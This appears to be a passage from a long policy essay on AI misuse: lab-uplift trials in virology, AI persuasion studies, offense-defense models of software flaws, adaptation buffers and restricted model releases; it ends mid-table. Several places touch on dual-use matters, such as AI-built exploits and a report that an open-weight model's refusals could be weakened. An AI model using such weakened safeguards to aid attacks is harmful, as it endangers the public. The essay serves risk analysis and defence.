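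Laboratory work has produced much weaker results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

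The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI achieved this (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). But 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

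That interval includes a reduced chance of success, no effect and a doubling. A fivefold gain looks very unlikely for these models and users. But even a doubling would matter to anyone estimating how many people could carry out an attack, and the trial was too small to detect one reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

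The main outcome also did not capture some of the help that AI gave, because it required success at all three core tasks. The AI group did slightly worse at only one task, assembling DNA, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better results on the other two core tasks therefore could not raise the main outcome by much.

That weakness may already be gone. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), written for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American think tank, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. By contrast, a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method.

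The trial is therefore a poor guide to the effect of 2026 models. The newest models in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived partway through. However, better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work. Even participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models, and the September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relies on this one for evidence about laboratory work. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

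Even a large uplift in the laboratory might raise the risk of an attack by much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows how much weight informed people give to the other obstacles.

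### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study safely, because researchers can ask people for real money and give it to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The researchers come mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford. In one experiment, AI changed people's opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

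Another experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had an unrelated chat, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had the unrelated chat, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

This outcome is close to real behaviour, since a fraudster also wants a payment. The experiment also measures something like uplift, because it compares AI with the skilled people a criminal might otherwise hire. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from handing over one's savings, and the participants were paid volunteers, whereas a fraudster first has to get a stranger to reply.

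The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. This fading is a serious limit for a propagandist who needs people to hold an opinion until election day, but it matters much less to a fraudster, whose victim has to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

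AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which favours anyone willing to lie.

The experiment may still understate how much AI helps a criminal, because it compares one conversation with another. A person can hold about six ten-minute conversations in an hour, while a model can hold thousands at once. The increase in attempts could therefore matter far more than the threefold gain per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches tends to vary much more than how persuasive it is.

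### What holds harm back, and what can release it

Harm may stay low because attackers lack something that AI cannot provide. For a biological weapon, this could be equipment or regulated materials, neither of which participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to obtain. Practical skill is a more doubtful barrier. Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But 93% of that group failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

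Lack of intent also limits harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the risk researcher David Manheim as saying that "most people don’t want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. This protection exists partly because the same person seldom has both the motive and the skill, so it weakens if a model can supply the skill. Lack of intent protects people much less against fraud, because far more people are willing to steal than to commit mass murder.

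Defenders also prevent some of the harm that growing capability would otherwise cause. For instance, Anthropic's bans presumably stopped some of the 832 users before they did any damage, although those users could have switched to another model.

A single obstacle can hold back harm for years while attackers' other abilities improve. Suppose an attack has three stages, with success rates of 60%, 10% and 50%, so the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If AI raises the first and third stages to 90%, the overall rate reaches only about 8%. If a later model then raises the second stage from 10% to 60%, the overall rate jumps to about 49%. Without the earlier improvements, it would have reached only 18%, so part of the jump comes from progress that had seemed to make little difference.

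People can be slow to learn how to use AI, which can have a similar effect. Many participants in the laboratory trial never showed the models a photograph of their work, though doing so might have helped them find mistakes. Other companies may need months to build good tools around a new model, so any extra harm could come well after its release.

People who extrapolate from tests and people who expect a lag may therefore each be right about different threats. If the main obstacle is a shortage of people who want to cause an epidemic, better test scores may change little. But if the obstacle is bad advice about one laboratory procedure, the next model may remove it, and harm could then rise quickly. A lack of incidents so far is consistent with both cases, so analysts need to determine what the obstacle is and whether AI is getting better at overcoming it.

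### Data that would settle the question

Incident counts would be more useful if they had a stable denominator. A security company that signs up more customers will see more attacks even if each customer's risk stays the same. Counting attacks per thousand organisations would correct for this if investigators followed the same group each year and used the same definitions.

Investigators could also estimate how many attacks they miss by using two independent monitoring systems. Suppose one system finds 60 attacks, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second system has found half of the first system's attacks, so it probably finds about half of all attacks. Since it found 50, the estimated total is about 100. If the systems find 80 and 75 the next year, with 60 on both lists, the estimated total is still 100. The number of different attacks on record has risen from 80 to 95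 only because detection has improved. If both systems miss the same well-hidden attacks, the estimate will be too low.

Attackers' costs would show whether AI is making crime easier. The October 2026 campaign cost about $50 per break-in, but one figure cannot show a trend. Researchers would need similar figures over several years, both for attackers who use AI and for those who do not. The prices criminals charge for access to hacked networks could partly make up for the missing data. If break-ins became cheaper, those prices should fall, unless demand for access grew just as quickly.

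In biology, the greatest need is for repeated trials with current models. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's researchers proposes running them about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four leading models. The researcher considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, and says trials of expert teams, which might matter more for the worst attacks, would be harder to run.

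New trials also need to be larger or easier to complete. At the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If more time or simpler tasks let 40% of the internet group finish, about 100 people per group would be enough. Each trial should include a new internet-only group, since online guides and videos also improve. Another group using the mid-2025 models would show how much of any gain came from better models and how much from people's growing experience with AI.

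## Whether defence keeps pace when both sides gain

Tools that find software flaws help defenders as well as attackers, but equal gains from AI do not necessarily cancel out. In the branching model of exploits, doubling the strength of both sides could leave the defender much worse off. Other models give more hopeful results, and differ mainly in what they assume about how defenders find and fix weaknesses.

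### How the balance changes with investment

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. They start from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. This function yields two measures of the balance: how much the attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a chosen level of success, and how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of investments, such as equal spending.

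Some earlier definitions implied that the ratio of attack to defence spending needed for an attack to succeed was constant, so that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million would just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this ratio often changes as both sides spend more.

Their simplest example is a ground invasion. A border has ten points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but at each one it loses twice as many troops as the defender has there. No more than one division fits at a point. The table applies their formula to these numbers.

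| Divisions on each side | Divisions that break through | Attacking divisions needed to get one through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | No number is enough |

When each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a division at each and gets 1.2 divisions through in total. When each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division at each point, which is just enough to stop a full one. Adding troops to both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

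Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same logic in the fall of France in 1940. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited that gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, the line might have had no gap.

### Searching for the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them do not. In the model, a system has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. A flaw is usable only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. With ten flaws and equal effort, the expected number of usable flaws rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls back to zero when each side finds all ten.

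That version assumes that every hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last. In practice people find the easy flaws first, so a version with diminishing returns is more realistic. Let k be the effort that each side puts into searching. The attacker finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−k), and the defender misses it with probability e^(−k). If the searches are independent, the chance that the flaw is usable is

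**(1 − e^(−k)) × e^(−k)**

| Effort on each side, k | Attacker finds the flaw | Defender misses it | Flaw is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

An equal increase in search effort helps the attacker when both sides have searched little, because they rarely find the same flaw and the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, but it helps the defender once both have searched enough that the defender has found nearly everything. Doubling both sides' effort from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of a usable flaw from 9% to 15%, while doubling it from 1.5 to 3 cuts the chance from 17% to 5%. To know which side an equal gain will help, a defender would need to estimate how many of its flaws nobody has found yet, which is hard.

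Garfinkel and Dafoe think that better tools for finding flaws could favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. They add that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when both use automated tools than when both rely on human searchers, which would help defenders from the start. If both sides' tools found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who searched no harder than the defender would never have a usable flaw, because the defender would have found it too.

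### What the hopeful result depends on

The calculation assumes that both sides put in equal effort, that no new flaws appear, and that the defender repairs each flaw as soon as they find it. Real defenders often meet none of these conditions.

If attackers raise their effort to 3 while a company stays at 0.1, the chance that a given flaw is usable is 86%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations whose defences, like this company's, trail well behind the best. A shortage of skilled attackers once protected many of these organisations, but AI could ease that shortage even if the organisations have adopted no AI themselves. A strong defender is much less exposed to unequal effort. At a defensive effort of 3, the defender misses only 5% of flaws, so the chance that a given flaw is usable cannot exceed 5%, however hard attackers search.

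If developers keep adding new code, the stock of flaws never runs out, and attackers and defenders race to find each new one. Suppose both sides are equally fast and have the same chance of finding a given flaw every day. Attackers then find half the flaws first, whether the average search takes 30 days or three. Faster searching still helps defenders by cutting the attackers' average head start from 30 days to three. But the share of flaws that attackers find first doesn't fall towards zero, as it would if the stock were fixed.

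Slow repair can undo the benefit altogether, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed. Two papers from 2026 model this problem.

### AI on both sides of the queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. In the paper's AI example, the defender's patching capacity is constant, while the rate of exploits rises in proportion to the number of open flaws.

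The baseline is a world without AI. In one alternative, AI multiplies rates by four for both attackers and defenders. In the other, only the attackers have AI. New flaws also arrive four times as fast in both alternatives. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Per unit of time | No AI | AI on both sides | AI for attackers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Patching capacity | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
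| Exploits, as published | 2.06 | 8.24 | 13.23 |
| Exploits, if patches and exploits add up to new flaws | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

The last row corrects an inconsistency in the published figures. Every flaw in the model must eventually leave the queue, so patches and exploits should add up to the number of new flaws. Without AI, however, 2.5 patches and 2.06 exploits account for only 4.56 of the five new flaws. The correction doesn't change the overall pattern, in which AI on both sides multiplies exploits by four and AI for attackers alone multiplies them by six or seven.

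The fourfold rise comes entirely from the assumption about new flaws. If AI made attacking and patching four times as fast but new flaws still arrived at five per unit of time, the defender could patch ten in that time and keep the queue short. In the same model, exploits would then fall from 2.5 to about 0.1. Equal gains can therefore greatly help or greatly harm this defender, depending on whether AI also adds to the supply of flaws.

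AI probably does add some vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cites expert warnings that AI introduces vulnerabilities in over 10% of the code it generates. Better search tools also find old flaws, which lengthens the queue of flaws to patch. But nobody has shown that AI increases the supply of flaws by the same factor as it speeds up patching, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

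In the model, spare patching capacity also greatly reduces the number of exploits. In another example, 100 new flaws arrive per unit of time. Yun and colleagues report 6.79 exploits if the defender can patch 100 flaws in that time, and 0.29 if it can patch 200.

The paper uses real data, but not to test its claims about AI. The data cover 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024, with the dates when people found and fixed each one. Very long repair times are much more common in the data than a simple model predicts. The data include no record of attacks, so they can't be used to measure the rate of exploits.

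The same data suggest that defenders could leave fewer flaws open without increasing their total effort. In a simulation with the real arrival dates, a learning program moved patching effort to the times when the queue was long, and the average number of open flaws fell from 268 to 147. A real team would probably gain less, because the simulation lets effort move freely and treats every flaw as equally important.

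### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders who buy better tools for finding flaws may also create more work than they can handle. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation as a network in which an intruder can move from one system to the next. As in the earlier patching example, the backlog grows once flaws are found faster than the team can fix them.

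A growing backlog delays repairs, and it also makes overloaded staff worse at choosing what to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. The delay itself becomes more dangerous because attackers with AI need less time to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Suppose a repair takes 30 days and building an exploit takes 20, so attackers have ten days to use it. If AI cuts their 20 days to five, the defender has to halve its repair time to keep the window at ten days. If the defender also becomes four times as fast, the window shrinks to two and a half days. Equal gains help the defender in this example, as long as they apply to repair and not just to discovery.

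Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with discovery up to ten times its normal speed. The most detailed results come from an eightfold speed-up in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Without extra defences, the measure of how far an intrusion spread reached 0.838. Doubling repair speed cut it to 0.587. Segmentation, modelled as weakening the links between systems by 60%, cut it only to 0.790. Both defences together cut it to 0.548.

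These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that segmentation can do more than faster repair in hub-dominated networks, but they support its other main claim, that combining the two works best. Even with both, attackers compromised systems holding a fifth of the network's value within about two and a half of the simulation's 70 steps. Because every defence fails so early, the simulation is a poor guide to which one a real company should buy. Faghani invented all the inputs and asks readers to treat the results as qualitative.

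The model also understates the benefit of finding flaws. It treats a flaw as dangerous only once someone has found it and added it to the backlog, so faster discovery can do almost nothing to reduce risk. This assumption is reasonable if findings leak or attackers have the same tools. But a company that privately finds a flaw a month before attackers do has an extra month to fix it, even if its repairs are slow. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the opposite simplification by treating finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it. Most organisations are somewhere in between, and faster repair moves them closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's more hopeful model.

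### What past technologies did to the balance

Another argument, from history, is that AI will not upset the balance for long because earlier technologies did not. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overrun computer networks. War deaths per head varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, although armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a visible rise in biological attacks.

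A possible reason is that most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, and a hacking group has to protect its own computers. A technology that favours either attack or defence may therefore change the parties' relative power very little.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of permanent collapse. But although the rate of war deaths had no trend, it swung between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. In today's population, that would be between about 80,000 and eight million deaths a year. A similar swing in pandemic deaths would be a disaster even if the rate later returned to normal.

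The death rate is also a weak measure of the balance between attack and defence. The First World War favoured defenders but killed millions, and a war's death toll depends heavily on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. Losses from computer crime are a weak measure too, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. If attackers had gained a lasting advantage in the 1990s, online banking might never have grown, and losses from it would still look small. Cheap genome sequencing is too recent for a few quiet years to prove much.

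Technology has also shifted the balance permanently at least once. During the Second World War, teams of experts broke the ciphers of major powers. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly. That change favoured defenders, but it shows that large, lasting shifts are possible.

### What defenders must do to benefit

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if two conditions are met. AI has to reliably perform the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and attack methods. They could then gain more because they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way, but CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

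Defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. An attacker whose tool fails nine times in ten can try again, but a hospital cannot use a patching tool that shuts down its patient records once a month. Lohn counts this need for reliability among the attacker's advantages, along with the defender's heavier bureaucracy. The defender's advantages on his list include the ability to design and monitor its own network. An AI system that monitors the whole network would build on those strengths, but it would also become a valuable target.

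Lohn has since warned, in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), that large-scale attackers who adapt as they go could break down defence in depth, the traditional practice of placing several layers of protection in an intruder's path. If AI agents can learn to pass each layer in turn, a defender who adds layers without changing them may gain little.

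The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that attackers are likely to benefit first because defenders, whose security work has become heavily bureaucratic and focused on compliance, are slow to adopt AI. It predicts that defenders will eventually gain the advantage, partly because security companies can train models on data from all their clients. The think tank CNAS (2025) says AI has helped defenders so far but warns that more autonomous models could give attackers the advantage. Both accounts fit the rise and fall of the attackers' advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, though neither shows where it peaks.

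CSIS offers the most specific remedies. It recommends that organisations use the best available models to find, rank and repair flaws in their own systems, and then have AI systems keep watching for new ones. Repair has to speed up along with discovery, or flaws will pile up in the backlog Faghani describes. CSIS also recommends that developers give trusted defenders access to their strongest models.

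Many defenders could not do this alone. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, small firms have little security staff, and water and electricity utilities run old control systems that need custom repairs. CSIS asks Congress to provide money and large technology companies to provide tools and expertise. It also notes that small firms can get much better protection by moving their data to large cloud providers, although the connection to the cloud remains a weak point.

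CSIS reports that AI has sped up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results come from pilots and controlled settings. It expects severe vulnerability until defenders have widely installed AI systems for this work, so much depends on how long they have before attackers get comparable models.

### Whether biology and fraud follow the same pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give general conditions under which more investment on both sides eventually favours defence. The most demanding is saturation, which requires that a defender with enough money can fully cover every possible line of attack. Full coverage of a line must also stop attacks along it almost completely.

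Missile defence probably fails the saturation test. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. Ten missiles lead to two hits and a hundred lead to 20, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the air with interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

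Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and phishing to future work, but their conditions suggest how each might differ from software. A software company can write one patch and copy it to a million machines, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, then reach each person separately, and some people will refuse it. The number of possible pathogens also has no clear limit, so a defender who prepares for them one at a time may never reach saturation. More investment on both sides could then keep favouring the attacker.

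Two facts make biology less one-sided. First, defenders don't have to protect everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, making two-thirds of people fully immune is enough to stop the spread. Second, although there may be countless pathogens, they spread between people by only a few routes, so indoor air filters can work even against unidentified ones. Saturation is therefore easier to imagine for defences that block a route than for vaccines, though installing filters in most buildings would be expensive and would not stop infection at close range. Governments also spend far more on public health than any terrorist group could spend on an attack, so the assumption of equal effort is probably too pessimistic here.

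Fraud looks more like missile defence. Fraudsters can keep inventing new lies after a bank learns to recognise one false invoice. A bank that stops 95% of fraudulent payments will miss 50 out of 1,000 attempts and 500 out of 10,000, even if AI lets it check ten times as many payments. To hold losses at 50 when there are 10,000 attempts, it would have to stop 99.5%. It could do that by blocking more payments, but if it wrongly stopped just one honest payment in a thousand, a bank that handles a million payments a day would block about 1,000 honest payments daily.

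## How long defenders have, and whether to restrict access or adapt

Defenders gain most from a powerful new model if they can use it before attackers can. Anthropic tried to give them that lead in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations. Some analysts want such restrictions to last for many years, while others think restricting access can only give defenders time to prepare.

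### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. She bases the idea on how costs change. Each new generation of the best models costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million to match after four years.

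The second trend matters more for misuse, because someone who wants to hack a power grid only needs a model that is good enough to do it. A government can watch the few computing clusters large enough to train the best models, but to keep a fixed capability out of reach, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land becomes a suspect because soil contains traces of it. The buffer can also end long before training becomes cheap, because once one developer releases an open-weight model with that capability, anyone can have it.

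Toner would lengthen the buffer by using better testing to reveal dangerous capabilities sooner, so that it starts earlier, and by having developers delay wide release, so that it ends later. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

She doubts this strategy would be enough if AI advanced very fast, because several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The October test, in which GPT-6 Astra did much better inside a coding tool, suggests how such a jump could happen.

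### The case for lasting restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter one another but cannot rely on deterring terrorists, so they must limit what terrorists can do. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where their owners had declared them. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.

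They want developers to protect their models' parameters against terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't ask developers to keep out a superpower's spies, because they consider that implausible. They also suggest an international ban on releasing the parameters of any model with an expert virologist's skills. For models that stay under a company's control, they recommend refusals, filters and identity checks, so that a vetted virologist could still get help that an anonymous user could not.

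The best argument for restricting access is that a company can still release a model's parameters after holding them back too long, but cannot undo a release made too early. This matters most for pathogens because they reproduce, so a single successful attack could cause a pandemic.

Controlling chips is the weakest part of the plan. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train models and their test performance, but later developers can still reach the same performance with less computing. Toner considers export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. Chip scarcity would still limit how many copies of a model an attacker could run, unless the attacker rented chips, as one hacker did after commercial models refused to help.

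Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution". They say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, which is close to Toner's view. The remaining disagreement is about how much time restriction can provide and how much intrusion that time would justify.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the drawbacks of restricting access are too great. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

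Kapoor and Narayanan expect modest restrictions to grow. If publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, a government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and then commercial ones. It might eventually need to control where researchers could work. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

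Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help society withstand attacks than restrict access. For years, software tools that anyone could download have been better than any human at finding some kinds of flaw. Defenders used these tools on their own systems and ended up safer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions cause harm, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites in the internet's early years. They also accept that a short restriction might help hospitals, schools and power grids today.

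Encryption is a poor guide to biology, because defenders in biology cannot send everyone a patch overnight. Adaptation also has some of the drawbacks that Kapoor and Narayanan object to in restrictions. They recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would burden honest laboratories before any known AI-enabled attack. Adaptation also requires many agencies, legislators and companies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is bad at organising this. A president acting alone can order a restriction, which makes restriction tempting even where adaptation would work better.

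### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues ask what society can change once a capability has spread. An attacker still has to use it, the attack has to succeed, and that success has to lead to wider damage. Society can intervene before each of these steps. The table adapts their examples.

| Intervention | Theft of company secrets by phishing | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful use | Hide staff contact details | Prosecute attackers across borders |
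| Defend against it | Warn staff about suspicious emails | Use AI to find and patch flaws |
| Remedy its effects | Plant false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

In the harm equation, avoidance mainly reduces attempts, defence reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage per success. These factors are multiplied together, so modest gains compound. If avoidance cut attempts by 20%, defence cut the success rate by half and remedy cut the damage per success by 40%, only 24% of the harm would remain.

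Because threats change, Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly identify and forecast the risks, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The results of each round inform the next forecast. This cycle can be very slow. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If a hospital needs 12 months for one round and the buffer lasts four months, its first improvements arrive eight months too late. They therefore also recommend that companies release their best models in stages. They present adaptation as a complement to restriction, which becomes harder to enforce as more organisations learn to build capable models.

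### How long the buffer is

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

A later comparison gives a similar figure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. On a test of attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so GLM-5.3 lagged it by four to five months on this test. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many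 other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. One test cannot show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview in general, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. But Anthropic also found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of the model's normal abilities.

Other closed models caught up even faster. GPT-5.5, a comparable model, was generally available within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. Criminals could not use it freely, because OpenAI can refuse requests and ban users, but the buffer now depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restriction. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

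None of these figures applies to biology. Epoch AI's estimate concerns general ability, and AISI's concerns hacking, where a model that can build an exploit can do most of the attacker's work. An attacker who gets answers to virology questions from a model still has to grow the virus. Developers can also try to remove virology knowledge from an open-weight model without making it worse at programming, which would lengthen the lag in biology alone. Nobody knows when the biological buffer began, since the only large laboratory trial was inconclusive.

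### What defenders can do in four months

Four months is enough time for some defences and far too short for others. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Chrome took two hours to block a set of compromised website certificates in October, and that US federal agencies had three days in November to patch a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for remote access. The table compares these times with slower ones.

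| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Block compromised certificates in Chrome | 2 hours |
| Patch the OpenSSH flaw in federal agencies (deadline) | 3 days |
| Write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview (average) | 2 weeks |
| Wait before publishing an unpatched flaw (usual limit) | 90 days |
| Develop and authorise the first Covid-19 vaccines after scientists published the genome | About 11 months |
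| Replace some internet-connected devices | Up to 20 years |

Anthropic's two-week average probably covers only fixed flaws. When Anthropic published the average, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported.

Installing a patch everywhere it is needed is often harder than writing it. In November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project fixed a serious flaw in Java on the afternoon it became public. But according to Hackaday, the owners of affected servers had to replace every copy of Java they had installed, including those inside packaged applications. The number of patches is also growing. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025, over 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 the following month. Administrators can start with the flaws that attackers are known to use, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued by mid-November, but this means waiting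 until someone has been attacked.

Attackers can also study the patches. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google discovered an operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. After releasing a patch during the buffer, defenders therefore have a second, shorter period in which to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. The buffer doesn't help against flaws that attackers have already found. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited one in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before a fix existed.

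Some systems are almost impossible to renew in time because their owners replace them so slowly. If a company replaces its connected devices evenly over 20 years, it will replace fewer than 2% of them in four months. It would do better to disconnect the most exposed devices or put them behind a firewall. Governments cannot stockpile a vaccine for an unidentified pathogen, but they can prepare factories, monitoring and stocks of protective equipment.

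### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many others depend on, and in June it added about 150 more. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. After the first month, the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed.

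The record for open-source software is much worse. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
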